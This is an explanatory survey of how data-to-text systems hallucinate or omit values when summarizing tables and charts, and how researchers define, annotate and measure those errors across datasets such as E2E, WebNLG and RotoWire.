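# Hallucinated and omitted values in generated summaries of tables and charts, and how they are measured

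## How tables and charts are turned into text

Data-to-text generation produces text that describes structured data, such as a table, a set of database records or the numbers behind a chart. Programs that do this write weather forecasts, match reports, product descriptions and chart captions. The neural systems that now dominate research write fluently, but they sometimes state values that are not in the data or omit values the reader needs.

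The input to such a system is a set of records. A record is one item of data, with an entity, an attribute and a value. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, give the example of a basketball database in which one record has the player Russell Westbrook as its entity, points as its attribute and 50 as its value. A small invented table, with a company's revenue in millions, shows the same thing on a scale that anyone can check by eye:

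| Quarter | Revenue (millions) |
|---|---|
| Q1 | 40 |
| Q2 | 55 |
| Q3 | 30 |
| Q4 | 70 |

The table holds four records, one for each quarter. Suppose that an analyst describes it as follows:

> Revenue fell to 30 million in the third quarter, then rose sharply to 70 million in the fourth.

Researchers call a human-written summary of a table or chart a reference text. Developers train many systems on reference texts and compare system output with them.

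The analyst had to settle two things, traditionally called "what to say" and "how to say it". What to say, or content selection, is the choice of which records to mention. The analyst mentioned the third and fourth quarters and left out the first two. But the word "fell" depends on the second quarter's 55 million, which the sentence doesn't give, and "sharply" is the analyst's own judgement of a rise from 30 to 70. How to say it covers the order of the facts, the division into sentences and the wording. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this stage can involve even when the content is fixed. In its example, three records give the astronaut John E Blaha's birth date, birthplace and occupation. The matching text is a single sentence that names Blaha once, puts the date and place in one phrase after "born", and turns the attribute "occupation" into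 the verb phrase "worked as".

### Templates, trained networks and prompted models

A template is a sentence with gaps, which a program fills from the data. For the revenue table, a template with gaps for the quarter and the amount would yield four correct but dull sentences. Wiseman and colleagues built a system like this for basketball. Its summaries open with a sentence about the two teams, repeat one sentence pattern for each of the six highest scorers (points, shots, rebounds), and close with a sentence about the teams' next games. The values are nearly always right because they come straight from the data. When the researchers ran an automatic fact extractor over the texts, about 99% of the facts it found matched the game's statistics. The fixed words can be wrong, though. The closing sentence always has one team playing the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other travelling to the Bulls,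 whatever the real schedule. Text from templates also tends to read stiffly. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) describes a system that turns each record into its own sentence, copying the entity and the value almost word for word. Judges placed it in the lower groups for text structure and fluency.

Neural systems learn from pairs of data and reference text, so nobody has to write the sentences in advance. In the usual design, an encoder turns each record into a list of numbers, and a decoder then produces the text one word at a time. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each word it could write next, given the data and the words so far, so that

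P(text | data) = P(word 1 | data) × P(word 2 | word 1, data) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, data) × …

Training adjusts the network to make the words of the reference texts as probable as possible. Many names and numbers are too rare for the network to have learned. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, therefore let their model copy words from the table. The basketball models of Wiseman and colleagues have a similar mechanism that, at each step, either copies a value or uses a word from the general vocabulary. In the basic version of this design, the same next-word predictions determine both which records the text mentions and which words it uses, without a separate component to select the content.

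A trained neural network can write fluently but perform worse on unfamiliar material. Gardent and colleagues' WebNLG competition tested nine systems, including the organisers' baseline, on subject categories from the training data and on new ones. By the main automatic score, the neural system that came first on the familiar categories came seventh on the new ones. A system with a handwritten template for every attribute, including those that occurred only in the test data, went from eighth to first.

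Prompted language models need no training on the task. A user writes out the table as text and adds an instruction such as "describe this in one sentence". The prompt may also include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, used few-shot prompts and chose the examples with the most similar data for each input. They compared recent models, among them GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4, with T5, an older pretrained network that they trained further on each dataset. Earlier studies had put zero-shot models tens of points behind trained ones on automatic scores. The gap is now a few points, and human annotators found unfaithful content in a similar share of outputs from both kinds of system. The trained network garbled or dropped records more often, while the prompted model tended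 to add details that the data did not support.

Prompting can also be used on data for which nobody has written reference texts. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) worked with weather series, ice hockey games, phone specifications, encyclopedia facts and health charts. They entered the charts as rows of comma-separated numbers, effectively treating them as tables. Some inputs ran to about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room in a prompt for solved examples.

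### The datasets behind the evidence

Five public datasets recur in research on wrong and missing values. Their reference texts vary widely in reliability because they were produced in very different ways.

| Dataset | Input | Size | Average text | Origin of the reference texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | Three to eight attributes of a restaurant | 51,426 texts for 6,039 inputs | 20.6 words | Crowdworkers wrote them from the data |
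| WebNLG | One to seven facts from DBpedia | 25,298 texts for 9,674 inputs | 22.7 words | Crowdworkers wrote them and others checked them |
| WikiBio | The fact box of a Wikipedia biography, about 20 fields | 728,321 biographies | 26.1 tokens | First sentence of the article |
| RotoWire | 628 records for a basketball game | About 4,900 games | 337 words | Professional game summaries |
| ToTTo | A Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted | 120,761 training examples | 17.4 tokens | Wikipedia sentences that annotators revised |

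The texts in E2E, introduced in *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017), are restaurant descriptions written by paid crowdworkers. For about a fifth of the dataset, the workers saw a picture with icons on a city map instead of a list of attributes. The pictures produced more natural language but also more noise. One input gives the name Loch Fyne, French food, a price under £20 and a family-friendly setting, but one of its reference texts mentions "wine and cheese at a low cost" and leaves out French food. The wine and cheese probably come from the icon. According to the original description of the dataset, workers could skip values they thought unimportant, but the final report on the E2E competition, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019), says the instructions asked for every value, with no penalty for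 skipping one. Either way, workers did leave values out, and in a random sample of 50 pairs, 30 texts covered the data exactly, 11 lacked something and 9 added something.

WebNLG was built more carefully. Its facts come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and each is a triple of subject, property and object, equivalent to a record. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, first collected sentences for single triples and removed the incorrect ones by hand. Other workers then merged those sentences into texts for larger sets of triples. Five people answered questions about each merged text, including whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". Texts that received three or more negative answers to any one question were rejected, which removed 8.7% of the collection. Later releases are larger, and Song and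 colleagues trained on one with 39,890 pairs.

Lebret and colleagues built WikiBio by pairing the fact box from each English Wikipedia biography with the article's opening sentence, assuming that the two would contain much the same information. The sentences were not written from the boxes, and the two often differ. Only about a third of the tokens in an average sentence also occur in the box. In the researchers' example, the linguist Frederick Parker-Rhodes, the box and the sentence even give different months of birth, presumably because someone edited one and forgot the other. The WebNLG team read 50 random pairs and found none in which the data and the text matched. The sample was small and the standard strict, but the result explains why they considered the dataset unfit for training a system that should express exactly what it receives.

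RotoWire has by far the longest texts. Wiseman and colleagues chose summaries from a site for fantasy basketball players, who are mostly interested in a game's statistics, because they hoped the writing would stay close to the numbers. It mostly does, but some summaries include claims that can't be derived from the score table, such as that a team was "in desperate need of a win". The researchers also collected about 10,900 game reports written by fans for other fans. All their models did badly on these, probably because so many of the reports focused on things outside the statistics. The team concentrated on the professional summaries instead.

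Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built *ToTTo* by editing Wikipedia sentences, aiming to keep them natural while making them as faithful as WebNLG's. An annotator received a Wikipedia table and a sentence that seemed to describe part of it, highlighted the cells that supported the sentence, deleted every unsupported phrase, and replaced pronouns with names where needed. A second annotator then corrected the grammar. One original sentence said that "she" (the sprinter Gabriele Becker) had won a German under-23 title and was then selected for the 1995 World Championships. The final version says only that Becker competed at those championships, individually and in the relay. The deletions cut the average sentence from 26.6 tokens to 15.9, which gives a rough idea of how much of an ordinary Wikipedia sentence the matching table doesn't support.

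### Reporting everything or choosing

The datasets also set different tasks. In WebNLG, the system receives a handful of facts and must include all of them in the text, so the content is already selected before generation begins. WikiBio and RotoWire provide all the records without marking which ones matter, and the system must summarize those that do. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction between tasks that call for all the records and tasks that call for the salient ones.

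The professional summaries in RotoWire leave out most of a game's statistics. Wiseman and colleagues' automatic extractor found, on average, about 13 of a game's 628 records in them, though the true figure is higher because the extractor misses roughly four facts in ten. The same extractor found about 50 records in the texts from the template system, which gives a full line of figures for each of six players.

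E2E and ToTTo lie in between. An E2E text should in principle cover all of its few attributes, but the workers who wrote the references could leave some out. In ToTTo, annotators do most of the selecting by highlighting cells, and a median table has 87 cells, three of them highlighted. Parikh and colleagues defend this compromise by arguing that open-ended summarization is so subjective that its outputs are hard to judge, while a task that specifies all the content in advance no longer tests whether a system can draw inferences from a table.

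The difference affects any count of missing values, because leaving out a record is a fault only if the instruction called for it. The analyst's sentence leaves out two of the four figures in the revenue table, which is a fault if the instruction was to report every quarter but not if it was to describe the latest movements in revenue.

Developers have mostly compared systems using overlap metrics, which count the words or short sequences of words that a generated text shares with a reference text. The standard ones are BLEU and ROUGE. Developers use automatic scores because human judging, as Dhingra and colleagues point out, costs too much to repeat after every small change to a system, whereas a program can score thousands of texts quickly.

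## What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in a generated text that the input data contradict or do not support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), machine translation researchers first used the word this way, for translations completely unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on tables and document summaries later extended it to smaller errors, such as a single unsupported phrase.

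Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the data, such as "Revenue rose to 60 million in the second quarter" when the revenue table gives 55 million for that quarter. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the data neither support nor contradict, such as "fourth-quarter revenue was double that of a year earlier" when the table has no figures for the previous year. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a basketball summary. The summary gave the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 4 losses when the table had 18 and 5, and it added that they had won two games in a row, though the table had no information about that.

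A statement can follow from a table without appearing in it. No cell contains "195 million for the year", for example, but the four quarters add up to it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of news articles, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) don't count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the source, as hallucinations. Some inferences are harder to judge than arithmetic. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees Celsius. The analyst's "sharply" in the revenue example raises the same difficulty, because logic alone doesn't determine how large a rise has to be before it is sharp.

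Studies also define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it misuses material from the source, whether or not it contradicts the source. One of their systems described the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article did not confirm. They classed this as intrinsic because the terms came from the article. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, it would be extrinsic unless the article contradicted it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead uses "extrinsic" for content with no basis in a model's training data. Counts of the two kinds from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

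Even a single definition can group different kinds of error together. Van Deemter shows this with data describing a cheap Italian restaurant. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "A veggie restaurant" both add the unsupported claim that the restaurant is vegetarian, but the second also omits the price and cuisine. Ji and colleagues' definition counts both as extrinsic hallucinations.

### True to the table or true to the world

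Suppose the company's fourth-quarter revenue a year earlier was 35 million. The claim that revenue had doubled is then true, although the system had no data to support it. The claim is an error if the standard is faithfulness, which is agreement with the input data, but not if the standard is factual accuracy, which is agreement with the world. The two standards can also give different results when the input data are wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief*, the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model writes 1998, which is correct but unfaithful.

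The best-known protocol for marking errors by hand judges accuracy. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) discuss a generated sentence saying that the Phoenix Suns would next play away against the Boston Celtics. They call the sentence "pure hallucination" because the system had no information about future games, but they would not have counted it as an error if it had been true. Under a faithfulness standard, it is an error even if true, because the system's input does not support it.

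Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, prefer an accuracy standard to strict faithfulness, mainly because they think a good summary should draw conclusions that are likely but not certain. For example, a basketball table may mark a game as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies without naming the city. A writer can fairly safely place the game in Memphis, because teams rarely play home games elsewhere. A strict faithfulness standard always counts "in Memphis" as an error, while an accuracy standard does so only if the game took place somewhere else. They argue that such inferences are much of what a text adds to a table or graph, and they don't want to discourage them. In medical reports, they would consider adding "probably".

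The other reasons are practical. Annotators who know basketball can check a claim on the websites they already use, without also finding out whether the system's data included it. Systems also differ in their inputs, and some receive statistics from earlier games, so a faithfulness check would need a different set of data for each system. When a system draws on databases, free text and the internet, nobody can say exactly what its input was.

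The first argument for a faithfulness standard is that an accuracy standard accepts invented details that happen to be true. A system that invents the next opponent will do so after every game, and some of its guesses will be right. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that judging factual accuracy takes an outside source of truth, whereas a checker can judge faithfulness against the material the model was supposed to use. For a company's unpublished revenue, there may be no outside source. Ji and colleagues also note that most researchers treat extrinsic content with caution even when it might be true, because nobody can verify it from the source, and that tolerance for it is very low in data-to-text generation.

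Maynez and colleagues measured how often such additions are true in news summaries. They had annotators mark the unsupported words in four neural systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles, then check the hallucinated summaries using Wikipedia and Google. More than nine in ten extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. At that rate, the two standards would seldom classify a machine's additions differently. But the one pretrained system had the highest share of true additions, so the classifications probably differ more often as models learn more about the world.

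The same annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce the articles. Those sentences were presumably accurate, but they often included facts that the article did not repeat, so a strict faithfulness standard would count most of them as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues favour accepting additions that are true and improve the summary, but acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus.

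Neither standard suits every purpose. A newspaper that publishes match reports needs them to be true, while a developer testing whether a system reads its table correctly learns nothing from a lucky guess. The choice of standard also affects tests of automatic checkers. Thomson and Reiter's annotators could look up any game, so their lists include errors that a program with only the table cannot confirm.

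### Six kinds of error in one passage

Thomson and Reiter sort errors into six categories, and they demonstrate them on a five-sentence passage assembled, with some editing, from the output of several systems. It reports that the Grizzlies beat the Suns 102–91 in Phoenix, describes the first half, gives two players' scores and announces the Suns' next game. It contains twelve errors:

| Words in the passage | Category | What the annotation says |
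|---|---|---|
| 5-2 (the Grizzlies' wins and losses) | Number | They had no losses |
| Monday | Name | Wednesday |
| Talking Stick Resort Arena | Name | US Airways Center |
| strong (first half) | Word | The Grizzlies did not play well in it |
| out-scored | Word | The Suns scored more in that half |
| 59 | Number | 46 |
| 42 | Number | 52 |
| leading (of Marc Gasol's 18 points) | Word | Mike Conley led with 24 |
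| Isaiah Thomas added | Context | Thomas played for the Suns |
| averaging 19 points | Not checkable | Sources don't give averages at that point in the season |
| on the road | Word | The Suns' next game was at home |
| Boston Celtics | Name | Sacramento Kings |

Names include people, places, organisations and days of the week, and numbers include those that are spelled out. The word category covers any other wrong word, whether the mistake is one of fact ("out-scored") or judgement ("strong"). A context error leads the reader to a false conclusion without stating it. For example, Gasol's 18 points for the Grizzlies come just before the sentence about Thomas, so "added" wrongly suggests that Thomas scored his 15 points for the same team.

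"Not checkable" covers claims that nobody could verify, such as what a player was worried about, and claims that would take too long to verify. Thomson and colleagues told annotators to go back no more than five games. Some annotators could still refute claims that went back further. For example, a team that has lost its last five games can't have won four of its last eight. The sixth category, "other", is for mistakes that fit nowhere else, and the passage has none. One generated sentence that might have needed it gave the Suns "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a record of 118 wins and no defeats. It also described a game that was not in the playoffs as part of a playoff series, and annotators struggled to say which words were wrong.

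These categories describe the wrong words but not how the error relates to the data. A wrong number can contradict the table, like the Grizzlies' two losses, or concern something the table lacks. One text credited the Miami player Hassan Whiteside with 37 points over two games. The true total was 33, but the system had no data for the earlier game. Thomson and Reiter kept the categories simple because some annotators could not work with the more linguistic ones they had tried, such as "incorrect referring expression".

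The scheme also works on shorter texts about ordinary tables, although studies of charts use some error types of their own. Thomson and colleagues applied it to a ToTTo example about the production of M36 tank destroyers. In the generated sentence, production increased to 50 in October, 93 in November and 96 in December. The first two figures are for the M36B1 variant, whose December figure was 44. They marked "M36" as a name error, "96" as a number error, and the "and" before the last figure as a word error, because it continued the increase when production had dropped. For a political table with many dates, they split the name category to count dates separately.

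### Hard cases

Annotators can correct some sentences in more than one way. In Thomson and Reiter's example, a text gives Lou Williams 30 points and six rebounds. Suppose that Williams actually had 14 points and one rebound, while Solomon Hill had 30 and six. An annotator could mark both numbers as wrong, or only the name. The instructions call for the fewest errors, so the sentence counts as one name error. This rule keeps a single mistake from inflating the count, but it assumes that the sentence was supposed to be about Hill, which nothing in the text shows. The rule also can't decide between corrections that involve the same number of errors. For example, "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if the annotator changes either the team or the player.

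Two careful annotators can find different errors in the same sentence. In one sentence about the Toronto Raptors, "the only other" Raptor to reach double figures was Dwyane Dragic, a player who does not exist, with a full line of statistics. One annotator assumed he was Goran Dragić of the Miami Heat and marked seven errors, including the team. Another assumed he was the Raptors' Lou Williams and marked nine, mostly numbers. The first annotation has fewer errors and is correct under the instructions, but it requires changing more characters of text. Thomson and colleagues concede that it isn't clear which annotation is right.

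Both annotators agreed that "the only other" was wrong. The phrase is hard to check even when the name is real, because the checker has to go through the whole team's scores and all the preceding sentences. It is true only if the named player scored at least ten points and the text has already mentioned every teammate who did.

Using "double-double" correctly also requires a calculation. A player has one after reaching ten or more in exactly two of five statistics (points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks). Thomson and Reiter report that the systems they studied almost always used the term incorrectly. Annotators disagreed over whether to classify such a mistake as a number error or a word error. The threshold also makes some small errors worse than others. If a player had nine rebounds, "ten" and "eight" are both off by one, but "ten" can falsely imply a double-double.

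The sentence about Isaiah Thomas is harder for any definition based on matching the data. Thomas did score 15 points, so a checker that reads the sentence by itself would accept it. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, argues that a literally true statement is still a hallucination if it leads readers to believe something untrue. For example, "Revenue rose to 55 million in the second quarter and to 70 million in the fourth" gives two correct figures from the revenue table, but a reader would picture steady growth and miss the fall to 30 million in between. Literal reading can also lead a checker to reject acceptable text. Van Deemter points out that a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" mentions walls that aren't in the weather data, but no sensible judge would call it a hallucination.

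Annotators sometimes disagree because they define a word differently. They split over a claim that the Milwaukee Bucks' "frontcourt" had done most of the damage, because some people use the term for three players and others for two. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary, but readers who already knew the word didn't look it up. Praise is even harder to judge. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook claims such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere" because nobody could prove them false in court, which amounts to dropping the faithfulness standard for opinions.

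A count of errors also treats them all as equal. Reiter gives the example of a summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly writing that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that makes more errors may therefore be safer if fewer of them are serious. The basic protocol doesn't record severity, though Thomson and colleagues suggest that others could add it.

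### How the annotation works and how reliable it is

Thomson and Reiter began by screening workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates had to be highly rated and hold an American bachelor's degree. They also had to find at least 70% of the errors in a text that the researchers had already annotated. Of the 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed did the main work.

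The three annotators each received every text in a Word document, with links to a basketball statistics site and about four pages of instructions. They marked each error, gave its category and added a correction or an explanation. A researcher then compared the three versions and kept every error that at least two annotators had found. The researcher also settled small differences, such as whether "the" belonged to the marked words, and chose the simplest version where annotators had described the same error differently. Thomson and Reiter tried five annotators per text, but the results hardly changed. With three, a 300-word text cost about 30 US dollars in pay and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

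Thomson and Reiter measured agreement on the type of error with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for several annotators on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They obtained 0.79, which is high for work of this kind. All three annotators agreed on 124 of 184 number errors but on only 29 of 80 word errors. When one annotator disagreed with the other two, that annotator had most often not marked the error at all, and in most such cases the researchers judged that the annotator had missed it.

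Thomson and colleagues tested the finished list by showing individual errors to four verifiers and asking whether each was real. About 95% of the errors shown were confirmed by at least three of the four. The often-quoted 98% also includes the 1,040 errors, more than half the list, on which all three annotators had originally agreed exactly. The researchers assumed these were valid and did not recheck them, which seems reasonable. However, three of the four verifiers were the original annotators, so the check was not fully independent.

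Single annotators found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the verified list, and between 92% and 98% of what they marked was a real error. The first range is slightly inflated because an error entered the list only if two of the three annotators had found it. Under that rule, their average could hardly have fallen below 67%, and errors that only one person noticed don't count as misses for the others. Any two annotators together found at least 95% of the listed errors. One careful reader therefore misses roughly one error in six, and a second reader finds most of those.

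*The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) compared three rounds of annotation from July 2020 to March 2021 and found that the average number of errors per text was stable, at 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7. The rounds covered different games but used the same systems and annotators. Counts for individual systems and error categories varied more, and nobody has repeated the rounds with different annotators. Researchers have since used the error lists to test a score based on extracted facts and, in a shared task, several other automatic checkers.

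### What the annotators found

The first round covered 21 basketball stories and produced 418 errors, about 20 per story. There were 184 number errors, 105 name errors, 80 word errors, 19 context errors, six uncheckable claims and three errors in the "other" category. The annotators had no majority on the type of the remaining 21 errors. Thomson and Reiter estimated that publishable sports stories could contain less than one error each, and preferably no more than one in every ten stories. For reports that support medical decisions, they put the limit at one error per thousand.

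The later rounds brought the total to 30 texts from each of three neural systems: the copying model of Wiseman and colleagues, a 2019 system by Puduppully, Dong and Lapata that plans the content before writing, and a 2020 system by Rebuffel and colleagues. Annotators also examined 40 of RotoWire's professional reference summaries. The table shows the average number of errors per text.

| Writer | Number | Name | Word | Not checkable | All errors | All except not checkable |
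|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues' system | 10.33 | 6.50 | 6.30 | 1.03 | 24.33 | 23.30 |
| Puduppully and colleagues' system | 7.50 | 5.67 | 4.37 | 0.93 | 18.80 | 17.87 |
| Rebuffel and colleagues' system | 4.67 | 5.53 | 4.63 | 0.83 | 16.83 | 16.00 |
| Human writers | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 3.25 | 4.83 | 1.58 |

Most of the improvement between 2017 and 2020 came from fewer errors in numbers. But the three systems wrote about different games, so small differences between them mean little. All 90 generated texts contained at least one error.

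These systems are now obsolete, but the protocol is still in use. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, adapted it for summaries by two prompted language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The input was a log of more than 450 plays per game instead of a table of totals, which makes the task harder. The study found 3,312 errors in 180 summaries. Error rates ranged from about 2.1 per 100 words, when each play was given as labelled fields, to 7.1, when it was given as a raw log entry. The older systems' averages correspond to roughly 6 to 8 errors per 100 words. If the two tasks are comparable at all, the newer models did much better than the older systems when given labelled fields, but little better when given raw entries.

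Sundararajan and colleagues also split the word category into objective errors, such as calling a free throw a layup, and subjective ones, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment". Two annotators independently marked nine of the summaries and agreed on 96% of the number errors but only four of the 13 subjective ones. Error counts that include subjective errors therefore depend heavily on the annotator.

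Human writers also make mistakes, more than Thomson and colleagues had expected. The researchers planted 355 artificial errors in the 40 human-written summaries to keep the annotators alert, and the final list of errors included 94% of them. Excluding the planted errors and uncheckable statements, they found 63 real mistakes, or 1.58 per text. One writer swapped the digits of a player's 34 minutes to make 43. Another called a team "desperate" when the annotators thought it was too early in the season to say so. The average professional summary has more errors than Thomson and Reiter themselves estimate is acceptable in a published story.

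The figure of 1.58 leaves out uncheckable statements because they aren't equally likely to be errors in human and neural summaries. Human writers made more than three per summary, while the neural systems made about one. The writers had first-hand information and knew the teams' histories, so many of their uncheckable statements may well have been true even though an annotator couldn't confirm them within five games. The systems had no such knowledge, and their uncheckable statements were almost always false. The neural systems make three and a half to five times as many errors as people when every uncheckable statement counts as an error, and ten to fifteen times as many when none does.

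## What counts as an omission

Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, defines an omission as important information that the text leaves out. A checker can find a hallucination by comparing a statement with the data, but finding an omission also requires someone to decide what was important enough to include, which can't be determined from the data alone.

A missing value is also different from a wrong one. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, count an omission only if no words in the text are a failed attempt to express the content, so that an editor would fix it by adding something. By this rule, "second-quarter revenue was 50 million" contains an error but not an omission if the table gives a different figure. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based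 RDF-to-Text Models*, call such failed attempts distortions. In their example, the data list Nurhan Atasoy as living in Istanbul and in Turkey, and as the winner of the State Award for Superior Achievement. The generated text contains two distortions: it names the winner as "Guran Ataturk" and the award as one for "Superior_Excellence". It mentions Istanbul but not Turkey, and the annotators marked Turkey as an omission, although most readers could infer the country.

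### Four standards for one table

Suppose that a system summarizes the revenue table as follows:

> Revenue rose from 40 million in the first quarter to 70 million in the fourth.

The analyst's sentence gave the third and fourth quarters instead. Which values either sentence omits depends on the standard:

| What the text should include | Missing from the analyst's sentence | Missing from the system's sentence |
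|---|---|---|
| Every record | Q1, Q2 | Q2, Q3 |
| The records in the reference text (here, the analyst's sentence) | None | Q3 |
| The records someone marked for mention (say, Q1 and Q4) | Q1 | None |
| The records a reader needs (say, any quarter below 35 million) | None | Q3 |

Requiring a text to include every record makes checking simple and suits tasks like WebNLG. But a text would then pass only if it included all four figures, which is too much for many purposes. *Natural Language Generation at Scale* (2019), a study of systems that answer questions from data, gives the example of the answer "1792", which is correct even though a check against the input would find three values missing. The study therefore compares answers with the reference text instead of the input.

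A reference text reflects what its writer chose to include. If the analyst had written only that revenue ended the year at 70 million, the system's sentence would omit nothing. Writers also leave things out by accident. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) show an E2E input about Cotto, a riverside coffee shop that serves English food. One of its references mentions neither the food nor the riverside, so a system judged against that text could drop both without penalty. Wiseman and colleagues' content selection score also relies on references, because it compares the records in a generated text with those in the human-written one.

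Omissions are simple to check when someone marks the required records in advance, as ToTTo's annotators did by highlighting cells. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) test whether each input fact follows from the text. They recommend this test for omissions only when the text should express every fact supplied to the checker. The difficulty then lies in choosing which records to mark. If nobody marks the third-quarter figure, leaving it out does not count as an omission, even if readers misunderstand the year's results without it.

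Under the last standard, missing content counts as an omission only if the text needs it for its purpose. A lender whose loan terms require at least 35 million in revenue every quarter has to know about the third quarter, while an investor comparing the start and end of the year may not. The checker ignores other missing data, since including unimportant data can make a text less useful. Reiter prefers this standard for summaries, but it is the hardest of the four to apply because the checker has to know both the subject and the reader.

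### The slot error rate

When a text should include every record, researchers often report a slot error rate. A slot is one attribute of the input, such as a restaurant's price range, and with its value it corresponds to a record. Dušek and colleagues used this formula in the E2E competition:

slot error rate = (missing + added + wrong + repeated values) / total slots in the input

Here is an invented text that was supposed to report all four quarters of the revenue table:

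> Revenue was 40 million in the first quarter, 50 million in the second and 70 million in the fourth, when profit was 12 million. Fourth-quarter revenue was 70 million.

The text omits the third quarter, adds the profit, gives the wrong second-quarter figure and repeats the fourth-quarter figure. That makes four errors for four slots, a rate of 100%, although two of the four values are correct. Additions and repetitions raise the number of errors but not the number of slots, so the rate can exceed 100% and is not quite the share of slots that a system got wrong.

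Definitions of the rate also vary. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser leave out repetitions, which would lower the rate in the example to 75%. An earlier formula, which *Natural Language Generation at Scale* attributes to Wen and colleagues, counts only missing and redundant slots. None of these totals shows how many values are missing. In the example, missing values account for 25 percentage points, which readers can learn only if researchers report each type of error separately.

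Researchers usually count the errors with a script that looks for phrases typically used to express each value. This works well on generated text, which tends to use common wording. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser checked 400 outputs by hand and found only two script errors. They also checked 200 human-written texts, whose wording varies more, and found that the script had made at least one mistake in 39 of them.

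### Omission rates on E2E and WebNLG

The E2E competition compared 20 entries and a baseline on 630 restaurant descriptions. Dušek and colleagues used crowdworkers and, separately, a script to estimate how many outputs had missing or added information. The table gives the results for four systems. Outputs with both problems count in both columns.

| System | Missing, crowdworkers | Missing, script | Added, crowdworkers | Added, script |
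|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA (handwritten templates) | 7% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Slug (neural, overall winner) | 18% | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| TGen (neural, baseline) | 24% | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| Sheff2 (neural, no check for missing values) | 65% | 94% | 12% | 6% |

Across all the systems, missing information was the most common error by both methods, but the exact figures are less certain. Nobody checked the crowdworkers' answers, and Dušek and Kasner later described them as unreliable because they overestimated the number of errors. The script can miss unusual wording, and TUDA's perfect score is probably due partly to its repetitive templates.

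Rates per slot look much lower than rates per text. Slug's slot error rate was below 1.5%, but 8% of its outputs were incomplete, because a typical test input had about seven slots and a text missing any one of them counts as incomplete.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser confirmed by hand that omissions were the main problem for TGen. In 100 outputs from a version trained on the original dataset, they found 22 missing values and no added or wrong ones.

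On WebNLG, Huidrom and colleagues collected 450 outputs, 30 each from three rule-based systems, ten trained neural networks and two prompted language models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2). Annotators marked 0.14 omissions per input fact for the rule-based systems, 0.22 for the trained networks and 0.20 for the language models. These figures overstate how many facts were missing, because a fact missing altogether counted as three omissions, one each for its subject, property and object. For the language models, 0.20 could mean that anywhere from about 7 to 20 facts in every 100 were affected. Only one annotator judged each output, so agreement between annotators could not be measured.

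Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, report a simpler figure, the share of texts with any omission. Six experts judged the outputs of three systems for 100 WebNLG inputs. They found omissions in 25% of the texts from BART, a trained network, and in 6% of those from Llama 3.3, a prompted language model. The third system, a rule-based program written by GPT-4.1, also had omissions in 6% of its texts. Average agreement over all the questions was high (kappa 0.83).

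Models omit more facts when the input data are unfamiliar. In Huidrom and colleagues' sample, there were 0.30 omissions per fact for inputs with unfamiliar properties and 0.14 for other inputs. Faille and colleagues trained BART on WebNLG, used a program to flag texts with possible omissions, and had annotators check the flagged texts. The annotators confirmed omissions in 2,146 of the 6,367 texts for test inputs, or about 34%, compared with about 4% of the texts for inputs that BART had seen in training. Both percentages are minimums because nobody checked the texts that the program did not flag.

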